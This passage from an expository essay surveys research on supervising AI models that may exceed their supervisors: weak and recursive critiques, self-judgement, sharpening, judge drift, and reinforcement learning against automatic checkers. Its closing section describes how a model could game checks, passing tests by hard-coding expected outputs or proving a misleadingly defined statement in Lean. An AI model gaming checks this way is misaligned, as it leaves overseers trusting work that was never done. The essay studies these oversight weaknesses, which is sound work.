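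*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) appears to find the opposite. In Chen's method, a critic marks each step of a model's reasoning as correct, partly correct or wrong and proposes corrections, for up to four rounds. Chen writes that accuracy fell in all three cases where the critic was weaker than the model, but the detailed results contain only two such cases, both in competitive programming. The table gives those two, then some of the cases with a stronger critic.

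| Task | Model alone | Critic alone | Best result with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 78.9% | 77.8% | 15.4% |
| Programming | 70.0% | 60.0% | 41.2% |
| Programming | 70.0% | 80.0% | 36.3% |
| Science | 79.2% | 86.2% | 61.1% |
| Science | 71.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| Mathematics | 90.2% | 92.7% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 11.7% | 89.2% | 70.0% |

Stronger critics did harm too, so the weakness of the critic can't be the main explanation. Part of the explanation is how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose it is right on a fraction a of the questions, and that a critique repairs a fraction f of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction b of its right ones. The change in accuracy is

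(1 − a)f − ab.

Critiques help a model that is right 90.2% of the time only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The required ratio is much lower for a model that is right 11.7% of the time, because it has few right answers to lose.

That doesn't account for a fall from 78.9% to 15.4%, which means that at least four-fifths of the right answers were lost. Chen attributes the fall to the critic's inability to run the programs, since many errors show up only when a program is run. But a critic that misses errors would leave most working programs alone, so something else probably went wrong in the rewriting.

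Chen's baselines also look unreliable. One model working alone scored 26.7% on the mathematics problems, but 88.9% when it answered five times and took its most common answer. If each answer had a 26.7% chance of being right, at least one of the five would be right only 79% of the time, which is less than the 88.9% reported. The true baseline was probably higher, which would make the reported gain from critiques too large. Most of the figures come from single runs.

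The critics in the two studies also have different tasks. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the critic only has to give a useful direction, and the strong model works out what to change. Chen's critic has to find the faulty step and correct it, which is much closer to solving the problem. A weak critic may be able to give a useful direction even if it can't find and correct the faulty step, but neither study tried both tasks with the same pair of models.

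*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* then trains the strong model to answer without a critique as it would have answered with one. This raised average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct, so it needed the correct answers to the training questions. A supervisor who can't solve or judge the task could write these critiques but couldn't choose which ones to keep.

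### Tracing the knowledge to its source

In most of these experiments, the student's extra knowledge came from earlier training. The clearest evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who found that on many language tasks, showing their largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as training them on thousands. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits, which is enough to indicate the intended task but not to teach it.

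The student's earlier training need not have contained the answers. In another experiment, the student was an image model trained on unlabeled pictures. The supervisor, an older image classifier called AlexNet, correctly named the object in a picture 56.6% of the time. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and one trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. The student already grouped similar pictures together, but the names of the groups are contingent facts that it could get only from the labels.

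The labels were the main source of the extra accuracy only where the supervisor's errors were random enough to average out, as in the ridge regression example. In the critique training and the agents' search, some of the extra accuracy came from outside checks. Computation also helped, because a model uses more of it when it revises an answer, but these experiments don't separate its effect from the critique's.

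A supervisor without correct answers would have to rely mainly on the student's earlier training and use labels to indicate the task. The supervisor could measure the misfit but not the ceiling or the share of the gap recovered. When the two disagreed, the supervisor could not tell from the labels which of them was wrong.

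## Self-critique and training on the model's own judgements

A supervisor who doesn't have the correct answers can also have the model judge its own answers. The model answers each question many times and picks the ones it judges best, and training then makes those answers more likely.

Suppose you ask a model for 7 × 8 a hundred times. It answers 56 40 times, and the other 60 answers are spread over a dozen wrong numbers, so 56 easily wins a majority vote. If training makes the model always give the winning answer, its accuracy rises from 40% to 100%. But if the model had answered 54 sixty times and 56 forty times, the same training would have lowered its accuracy from 40% to zero. Over many questions, accuracy moves towards the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

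The improvement is compatible with the closed-loop bound, because the untrained model's parameters already determined which answer it gives most often. Training makes that knowledge easier to use. A model that gives the right answer, 56, a probability of 40% has a loss of log₂(1/0.4) ≈ 1.32 bits on it, and training brings the loss close to zero. Someone could have got the same answer from the untrained model by running it a hundred times and taking the most common answer. Training stores that result, so one run is enough.

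### The generation-verification gap

This procedure works only if the model's judgement favours its right answers over its wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure by how much. Write J(f) for the average accuracy of a model f, and J(f|g) for the average accuracy of the answers that remain after a judge g has filtered them. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f|g) − J(f).

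In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Suppose it answers correctly 40% of the time, and as a judge it keeps 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. It then keeps half of all its answers, 32% that are right and 18% that are wrong, so the filtered answers are 64% correct and the gap from the original 40% is 24 percentage points. A judge that kept right and wrong answers at the same rate would have a gap of zero, however strict it was. After training on the filtered answers, the model's accuracy rises by at least the gap minus any shortfall in reproducing the filtered answers' accuracy.

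Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from models of many sizes and had each model judge its own. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering. For larger models, they also computed a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement (24/60, or 0.4, in the example above). With the more stable ways of asking for a judgement, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining computation. An obvious weakness of self-judgement was that models scoring their own answers from 1 to 10 gave 10 more often than any other score.

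A model can fail to benefit from judging its own answers even when the task is easy to check in principle. Checking a completed sudoku grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, whereas filling in a large grid can take an enormous search. Yet on small 4-by-4 puzzles, only the largest models improved when their answers were filtered by their own judgements. Filtering raised the accuracy of one model with 72 billion parameters from 8.8% to about 25.8%. The smaller models apparently could not check the grids reliably.

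On trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, even for models that answered many of them correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model has either learned a fact or not, so checking its own answer doesn't help. However, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found that models learned to recognise a correct statement of a fact before they could produce the fact themselves. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a drug that cures an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and then levelled off.

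The two results are compatible because they come from different tests. Davidson and colleagues showed the model a candidate answer, but in self-improvement the model has to generate the candidates itself. A model that would recognise the drug's name but never writes it can't select it from its own answers. The same limitation applies to some of the internal knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, because the model failed to produce those answers in 1,000 attempts.

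Models also make errors in recognition. When Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Such a model would accept outdated answers if it judged its own work. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash also went through a stage of recognising facts they couldn't produce. With real share prices and basketball scores, this happened for events that had received moderate coverage.

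### Sharpening toward likely answers

A model's most basic judgement of an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* builds a theory on this judgement, in which training "sharpens" the model by concentrating its probability on the answers it already rates highest. The framework also covers other ratings, including majority votes and written self-assessments.

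A model needs training to give its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins with A with probability 0.6 and with B with probability 0.4. A has three possible endings, all equally likely, so each complete answer that begins with A has a probability of 0.2. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. Choosing the likeliest token at each step selects A and misses the likeliest answer.

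A model can quickly compute the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is fast for every model and question. The model is like the supervisor who can multiply but cannot factor. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* therefore describes self-improvement as a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one. Training doesn't have to make the best answer certain, because choosing the most likely token at each step is guaranteed to find it once its probability exceeds one half.

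Training on sampled answers requires the best answer to appear in the sample. If its probability is p, it appears about once in 1/p attempts. The average of 1/p over all questions is called the coverage coefficient. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities provably needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. An answer with a probability of one in a million is therefore impractical to find this way, however highly the model would rate it. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this limit, but the proof requires further assumptions about the model's structure.

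In the experiments, researchers drew 50 answers to each question, kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, and trained the model on it. This raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on a set of hard mathematics problems and by 12% on logic questions, compared with choosing the most likely token at each step. On easier mathematics problems the gain was only 2%. These are relative gains, and they're somewhat optimistic because they were measured at the best point in training.

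Sharpening can also make a model worse. Short answers tend to have higher total probability because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together. When the researchers selected GPT-3.5's answers by total probability, without any training, the short answers left out useful reasoning and accuracy on the easier mathematics problems fell. Sharpening can also reinforce errors. If a model already gives 54 the highest probability as the value of 7 × 8, sharpening will make that wrong answer more probable.

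### Predicting where improvement stops

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict how much such training will improve a model. They call the model a solver when it gives one answer, and a verifier when it gives several and selects the best. The verifier discards answers that the model scores low and, of the rest, selects the one with the highest probability per token.

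Let U_s be the average uncertainty of the solver's answers, measured as the negative logarithm of their probability, and U_v the same for the answers the verifier selects. Lower is better for both. The gap between them is G = U_s − U_v, and the theory assumes that the gap drives improvement:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b).

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants that the researchers fit to data. The solver improves faster than the verifier (α > β), so the gap shrinks, and improvement stops when G reaches b/k. If G₀ is the initial gap, the solution is

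U_s(t) = U_s(∞) + A e^(−k(α−β)t), where A = α(G₀ − b/k)/(α − β),

and the predicted limit is U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − A.

For example, let U_s start at 10 and U_v at 6, with k = 1, b = 0, α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The initial gap is 4, so A = 0.3 × 4/0.2 = 6. The solver's uncertainty falls from 10 towards 4, reaching about 4.8 after ten rounds. The verifier's uncertainty falls from 6 towards 4, where the gap closes and improvement stops.

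In tests over ten rounds of training, the curves fitted well, with an R² above 0.9 for Phi-4-mini. But many processes that level off look roughly exponential, so a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism. The verifier's uncertainty is also lower largely by construction, because it selects answers that the model finds probable. The equations even predict that a model that starts out worse can end up better. If U_s started at 12 instead of 10 and nothing else changed, the predicted limit would be 3 instead of 4. Sun and colleagues note that a larger initial gap leads to a lower final uncertainty, but making only the solver worse seems unlikely to help a real model, and the constants would probably change too.

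Accuracy rose along with certainty. Phi-4-mini went from 30.3% to 45.1% on the hard mathematics problems and from 73.4% to 88.5% on easier ones. It had practised on these problems without seeing their answers. Part of such a gain can come from formatting. Song and colleagues found that some of their models improved more after one round than the gap predicted, because the models had learned to put the answer where the grading program looked for it.

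Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the verifier's selections with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. This raised final accuracy on the hard problems by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points for a Llama model, but had little effect on the easier ones, where the models were already nearly as good as DeepSeek-V3. Whether the outside answers came early or late made little difference.

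### When accuracy falls again

Repeating the procedure soon stops helping. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the generation-verification gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues continued for 15 rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. They also measured how much each round's training data differed from the last. To do this, they trained a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then compared its average loss per token on the next round's text with its loss on the text it had trained on:

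learnable information gain = loss on the new round − loss on the previous round.

For example, the gain is 0.3 if the losses are 1.5 and 1.2, and zero if the two rounds contain the same kind of text. The gain reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The gain measures only whether text is new, so a round of new but meaningless text would also score well.

Wang and colleagues introduce this as a run of R-Zero, the majority-vote scheme, but elsewhere they describe it as a simpler loop that compared the model's answers with the correct ones. They list a separate R-Zero run, which peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and fell to 44.3% by round 15. If the second description is right, the loop with the steeper decline had an outside check, so the lack of one can't explain that decline.

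The model's answers had become less varied. With eight attempts at each problem, it solved 75.4% of the problems in round 4 but only 55.6% in round 15. The average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. Song and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety. A correct answer that a model gives 10% of the time has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts, but it will rarely win a vote, and training on the winning answers removes it.

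A loss of variety alone would not reduce single-attempt accuracy so much. A model that settled on its most common answer to every problem would keep its accuracy if those answers stayed the same. The model must therefore have moved from right answers to wrong ones on some problems.

The novelty measure was still useful for deciding when to stop training. Wang and colleagues applied it to six training methods, stopping when the gain had stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. The resulting models averaged 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds and 47.2% for the best round chosen in hindsight. The rule does not use correct answers, so a supervisor who has none could use it.

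### A judge that drifts

The model's standards can also change during training. Li and colleagues repeatedly retrained a judge with no fixed rubric on its own verdicts, and it came to reject nearly all of an unchanging set of answers. Each round began in a fresh context, so the change did not come from earlier verdicts in the judge's context. Its criticisms looked plausible in every round, and someone who read only one round could easily have missed the problem. Li and colleagues describe this as ongoing work and give no figures.

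Sharpening is one possible explanation. If a judge rejects a certain kind of answer 60% of the time, training it towards its most common verdict will make it reject that kind of answer every time. If it then becomes stricter with similar answers, it will reject more of them over half the time in the next round. The same process could make a judge too lenient if it started out leaning towards acceptance.

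A supervisor can look for drift in the judge by giving it the same answers after every round of training. A change in the acceptance rate must then come from the judge. But a constant rate doesn't show that the judge is right, since it may have been wrong from the start.

Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic system as an example of a fixed evaluator. In this system, one AI agent does the work and a separate agent evaluates it. It did much better than a single agent that judged its own work, but the comparison doesn't show that keeping the evaluator fixed helped, because the improvement could have come from using a separate evaluator.

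### Critiques that help a person judge

A model's criticism can also go to a human supervisor, who decides what to do with it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) was an early test of this. Labellers looked for flaws in written answers, sometimes with a list of criticisms from a model.

The labellers found more flaws with the model's help, and the extra writing slowed them only slightly. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the labellers also found more serious ones. Most of the criticisms they submitted used one from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those any further. They also gave the answers lower ratings. More criticisms and lower ratings don't necessarily mean better judgement, but a person can often confirm a specific flaw, such as a missing fact, after someone points it out.

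The model had learned to criticise from the same pool of labellers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* describes this as using models to help labellers be more careful. A person who can recognise a flaw may still overlook it after reviewing dozens of answers in a day, and the model's critique draws their attention to it.

### Criticising the critique

If an answer is too difficult for a person to judge even with a critique, the person might still be able to judge the critique, much as a manager reviews a subordinate's assessment instead of the original work. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging becomes easier with each further critique of a critique.

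They recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them experienced data labellers, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered the questions. Others saw two of these answers, with the reasoning behind them, and wrote a critique and an answer of their own. Others saw the two answers and two critiques, and did the same. Two subjects had one more level. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct.

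| Subject | Answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | One level higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | – |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | – |

Accuracy rose at every step. The participants' confidence also rose, except at the last step on the civil service exam, where it stayed level. The average time per question fell from 18 minutes to 14 in English reading and barely changed in mathematics.

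However, people at the higher levels could draw on more of other people's work. A critique of critiques takes about as much effort as five separate answers, because it needs two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. Wen and colleagues therefore compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same effort. Their advantage over the best such vote was between 0 and 4 percentage points, or fewer than three questions out of 64. The advantage one level higher was about 4 points in English and 3 in mathematics. Most of the improvement in the table could therefore come from pooling several people's work.

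The same participants then judged AI models' work on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of them. Two sizes of a Qwen model wrote the answers and all the critiques except those at the final level, which a person supplied. The table shows the percentage that the participants got right.

| Task and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
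|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Seeing the model's answers helped a lot. Seeing its critiques as well helped in three of the four cases, but the last step reduced accuracy in three of the four. The changes at that step were only one to five questions, so they could be due to chance. These results don't support the idea that judgement keeps getting easier at each level.

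The participants added little by the last step. Their accuracy ranged from 0.8 points below that of the AI critiques they were reading to 3.9 points above it, so a supervisor who simply accepted the model's conclusions would have done nearly as well.

### Errors that the critic shares

A further round of criticism helps only if the critic can see errors that the writer missed. Suppose a model gets 20% of questions wrong, and each round of criticism catches 80% of the remaining errors. One round leaves 4% wrong and two leave 0.8%. But suppose a quarter of the original errors come from a false belief that the writer and critic share, so criticism never catches them, though each round still catches 80% of the others. Then one round leaves 8% wrong and two leave 5.6%. More rounds can't bring the figure below 5%.

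Wen and colleagues found something similar when AI models did all the answering and criticising. They grouped the results by whether the two answers or critiques a model received were right. The table shows how often the model then answered correctly in each case.

| Input to the critic | Gemma 2 9B, critique | Gemma 2 9B, two levels higher | Qwen2.5 14B, critique | Qwen2.5 14B, two levels higher |
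|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

When both inputs were wrong, the critics almost never reached the right answer. Gemma became worse at this at the higher levels, where it had more mistaken text to read. When only one input was right, the critics did about as well as picking one at random. In most cases these models gained little or nothing from criticising their own work. They were small, and stronger models may well be better critics, but a stronger model can still share its copy's false beliefs.

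A different model can help as a critic if it makes different mistakes, as with the weaker critics that improved a stronger model's work, but it must also be able to find the errors. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, the gain from filtering rose with the size of the judge and fell with the size of the model that wrote the answers. They attribute the fall to stronger models making errors that are harder to detect.

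The trial in which people judged AI critiques did not fully test this problem, because Wen and colleagues left out every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. Identical answers would have given the critics nothing to compare. But a strong shared blind spot would make the model fail every time, so the trial excluded the questions where a human supervisor would most need help.

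## Self-play and training against an automatic checker

If a model answers that 7 × 8 is 54 and its critic makes the same mistake, more rounds of criticism will not correct it, but a program that multiplies will always reject the answer. Developers use automatic checkers like this in reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, the checker passes or fails the attempt, and training makes attempts like the ones that passed more likely.

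Some checkers only compare the model's answer with an answer key, so somebody must already have known the answer. Others apply rules, as when a program multiplies two proposed factors, referees a game of chess or checks a proof line by line. These checkers don't need the answer in advance, so they can check answers to questions that no supervisor can answer.

### How many bits a verdict carries

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit, and only when the model has an even chance of passing. If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, the average is

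−(0.01 log₂ 0.01 + 0.99 log₂ 0.99) ≈ 0.081 bits.

If one attempt in 100 passes the checker, each pass gives the model log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits and each failure about 0.0145 bits. At this rate, 10,000 attempts give it about 810 bits.

Small amounts of information from a checker's verdicts can add up to a full answer. Suppose a model must find which two different primes below 100 have a given product, and it guesses among the 300 possible pairs without repeats. The first verdict carries 0.032 bits. The model finds the right pair after about 150 guesses on average, and by then the verdicts have carried the full 8.23 bits needed to identify it. Like a proof checker's verdicts, they are informative only to a model that cannot work them out in advance.

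Published estimates are consistent with this arithmetic. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, a guide to a software library for training language models, repeats an estimate of roughly 1 bit per episode, meaning one complete attempt. That is too high for hard problems, since an episode with a 1% chance of success provides only about a twelfth of a bit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts pretraining at about 3 bits per token. As a rough check, it notes that GPT-4's parameters could store about 3 bits for each token of its training data. By these figures, 10,000 tokens of pretraining text would provide about 30,000 bits, while an attempt of the same length would provide at most 1 bit.

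The limit of 1 bit applies only when the checker returns just pass or fail. Zhao (2026) points out in *Why Code, Why Now* that a failed test doesn't show where a program went wrong, whereas a compiler's type error identifies a particular line. Identifying one line in a thousand takes about 10 bits.

Reinforcement learning works much better on language models than these counts might suggest. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, notes that strong gains can appear after as few as ten training steps. It attributes this to the fact that most of the bits in pretraining concern details of the text unrelated to the task, while every verdict concerns success. A few bits are enough if the pretrained model is already close to the skill, but they could never teach a model a language from scratch. Similarly, 20 bits from weak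 labels could pick one rule out of a million that the student already had. Most of what a model knows after such training must therefore come from its earlier training and its own search.

### AlphaZero and the grandmasters

DeepMind gave its game-playing program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. AlphaZero started with random moves and learned by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match reported in 2018, it beat the chess engine Stockfish by 155 wins to 6, with the rest drawn.

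AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games of chess. A win, draw or loss carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the results carried at most about 70 million bits. The results were not the only training signal, although *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that in systems like AlphaZero the reward had to supply all the bits. Before each move, AlphaZero explored possible continuations, and its neural network learned to predict which moves this search would favour, so the network could learn from every position as well as from the final result. In Gwern's terms, AlphaZero gained computation rather than information.

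Self-play also kept the verdicts informative. AlphaZero's opponent was always about as good as it was, so the result was hard to predict. A model that attempts a problem far beyond its ability fails every time, so the verdict is certain in advance and carries 0 bits.

Schut and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn what AlphaZero had found. They searched the network's internal activity for concepts and kept those that human games did not already reflect well and that another network could learn from example positions. Four grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first set.

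The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Schut and colleagues had also discarded any concept they could not teach to another network. Their result is evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but it does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable.

### Does the training add ability?

Training gave AlphaZero abilities it had lacked. A pretrained language model, however, may already solve a problem occasionally, and training may only make it do so more often. Yue and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. Models trained against a checker solved more problems than their pretrained versions on a single attempt, but fewer when given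 hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely and had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

Suppose there are ten problems, and the pretrained model solves each of them on 10% of attempts. After training, the model always solves six and never solves the other four, so it scores 60% for every number of attempts k. The pretrained model scores 10% with one attempt, but it overtakes the trained model at nine attempts, with 61%.

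One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME, which researchers often use for these comparisons, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, the trained models did better. The objection is weaker for programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a set of tests, and Yue and colleagues found that the pretrained models overtook the trained ones there too.

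*ProRL* (Nvidia, 2025) replied that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. After longer training on more varied tasks, its model solved some problems that the pretrained model did not solve in any attempt.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a case where training only selects among answers the model already gives. The task is to tell whether a row of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, which extends exclusive-or to many inputs. The model sometimes gives a short, immediate answer and sometimes a long one that works through the row first. The paper proves that the first round of training on successful attempts has the same effect as pretraining on data with a different mix of long and short answers.

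For example, suppose that 10% of the answers are long and always right, and the rest are short guesses that are right half the time. The checker keeps every long answer and half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double each round. After seven rounds, 93% of answers are long, and accuracy has risen from 55% to 97%. Pass@10 was already above 99.9% before training, so it could barely rise, but the model is now much better for someone who needs one reliable answer.

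The result can also depend on how many steps a problem takes. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps in a row and the model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, so even pass@256 will almost certainly be zero. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate to 99% per step, it will complete the proof 82% of the time. This would look like a new ability when measured by pass@256, although the model could already do each step half the time.

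The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as a new ability, and pass@k can't settle that. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, from July 2026, agrees with the sceptics that reinforcement learning can only move a model a short way from where it started. It adds that developers now often train a model first on examples resembling the target task, so that some attempts succeed. But short moves repeated over many steps can let a model produce proofs that it would practically never have produced before.

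### Problems that the model writes itself

AlphaZero's opponent improved along with it, but a fixed set of mathematics problems becomes too easy as a model learns. The model can write new problems by doing a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, it can multiply 83 by 97 and ask for the factors of 8051, even if it doesn't know how to factor. Some schemes reward the problem-writer when the solver succeeds about half the time, the rate at which the checker's verdict provides a full bit of information.

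*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* studies self-play on problems about computer programs. The solver has to work out a program's output from its input, its input from its output, or the program itself from examples of both. Running the program checks the answer. The researchers measured the problems' epiplexity, which is the structure a learner with limited computation could extract from them. Stronger problem-writers produced problems with more epiplexity, and problems that asked for the program had much more epiplexity than the other two kinds.

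During repeated self-play, however, epiplexity fluctuated sharply without rising steadily. The solver got worse and the problems became repetitive. Another team using the same kind of training had found that its problem-writer drifted towards trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged. The checker judged the solutions correctly, but its verdicts did not ensure that the problems were worth solving. The experiments were small, and the researchers estimated epiplexity from loss curves, a method that *Requential Coding* criticises for counting randomness as structure.

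Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, replaced pretraining itself with self-play. They began with two networks with random parameters. One network, the writer, produces short programs in a minimal programming language, a computer runs them, and the other network, the learner, learns to predict the output. The writer is rewarded for output that would push the learner's parameters in the direction they have recently been moving. Cowsik and colleagues had first considered rewarding output that was hard to predict, but a program can achieve that just by inserting random bytes. Random bytes push the parameters in no consistent direction, and output that the learner has already mastered hardly pushes them at all, so neither earns much reward under the scheme they chose.

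They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA without training it on any of them. Its prediction error fell steadily as the computing budget C grew, following the curve

L(C) = E + A C^(−α),

where L is the error in bits per byte and E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each kind of data. For most kinds, α was comparable to its value in ordinary training on natural data. That concerns only how fast the error falls, and says nothing about how low it gets. When they drew programs at random from a fixed distribution instead of training a writer, the error fell much more slowly, so the choice of programs mattered as well as the computation spent running them.

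Su and colleagues had found no benefit when their writer and learner both started with random parameters. The results may differ because Su and colleagues' writer produced its text directly, whereas in Cowsik and colleagues' study a computer carried out calculations that neither network had done, but the two studies also differ in many other ways. Cowsik and colleagues used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so their method did use a little information about natural data. Their learner could pick up patterns that occur in many kinds of data, such as copying and nesting, but not contingent facts such as the capital of France.

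### Results that mathematicians could check and had not found

A polytope is a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the largest number of edges you ever need to walk along to get from one corner to another. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter is never more than the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has 6 sides, 3 dimensions and a diameter of 3, so it exactly meets this limit. Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a polytope whose diameter was about 5% over the limit. That left the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says the diameter is always below some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and the number of dimensions.

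Mathematicians worked together online in 2010 to prove or disprove the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, without success (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Specialists did not agree on which answer to expect, and most would not have bet either way, according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a disproof by one of its internal models. Huiberts accepted it without looking at the argument, because it came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

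Nobody could have found the counterexample by trying shapes one at a time. Huiberts reports a chatbot's calculation that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten billion billion digits. People supplied the question and a way to recognise a valid answer. It is less clear what else they supplied because, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, OpenAI has not disclosed the model's instructions, how much computation it used or how far researchers guided it.

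The origin of the ideas is much better known for another result of that autumn, which concerns the 3SUM problem. The problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constant factors, the list would need 2^1250 numbers for the new method to halve the work, so it has no practical use. But many other results had assumed the hypothesis was true.

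Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the algorithm and checked the main results in Lean. The two authors simplified, strengthened and extended it. Earlier researchers had shown that 3SUM could be solved quickly given a fast way to multiply two long, thin matrices (tables of numbers) when only some entries of the result are needed. The new algorithm takes a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity of Arnold Schönhage's, and skips the operations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

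Vassilevska Williams later tested how close people had come. She gave two publicly available Claude models a student's 2023 notes on the failed attempts, Coppersmith's paper, and a paper containing some related conjectures. Each model refuted the conjectures in less than half an hour, and after a second prompt, both found a method fast enough to refute the 3SUM hypothesis. Without the student's notes, both models failed to refute the conjectures in all three attempts. Choosing Coppersmith's paper with hindsight gave the models a valuable hint, and each model had only one run with the notes.

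The refutation drew on at least three sources. Decades of human work supplied the identity, the multiplication method and the links between problems. Computation found a combination that worked, and Lean provided an outside check. The result shows that a model can supply a correct answer that its supervisors had looked for and missed. It doesn't show how much of Claude's skill came from training against checkers, since a model can also learn much of its mathematics from text.

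### What a checker leaves unchecked

Passing a test is much weaker evidence than a proof. Zhao warns that a model can pass by hard-coding the expected results. If the only tests of a multiplication program are 7 × 8 and 6 × 9, a program that stores 56 and 54 will pass both without multiplying anything. A proof covers every case, but only of the statement that was formalised.

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether 8051 is prime, and the model writes a Lean file that defines a prime as a number with no divisor between 2 and 80. Lean would accept a proof that 8051 is prime, because its factors, 83 and 97, are both above 80. Every step of the proof would be valid, but the supervisor would be misled unless someone read the definition.

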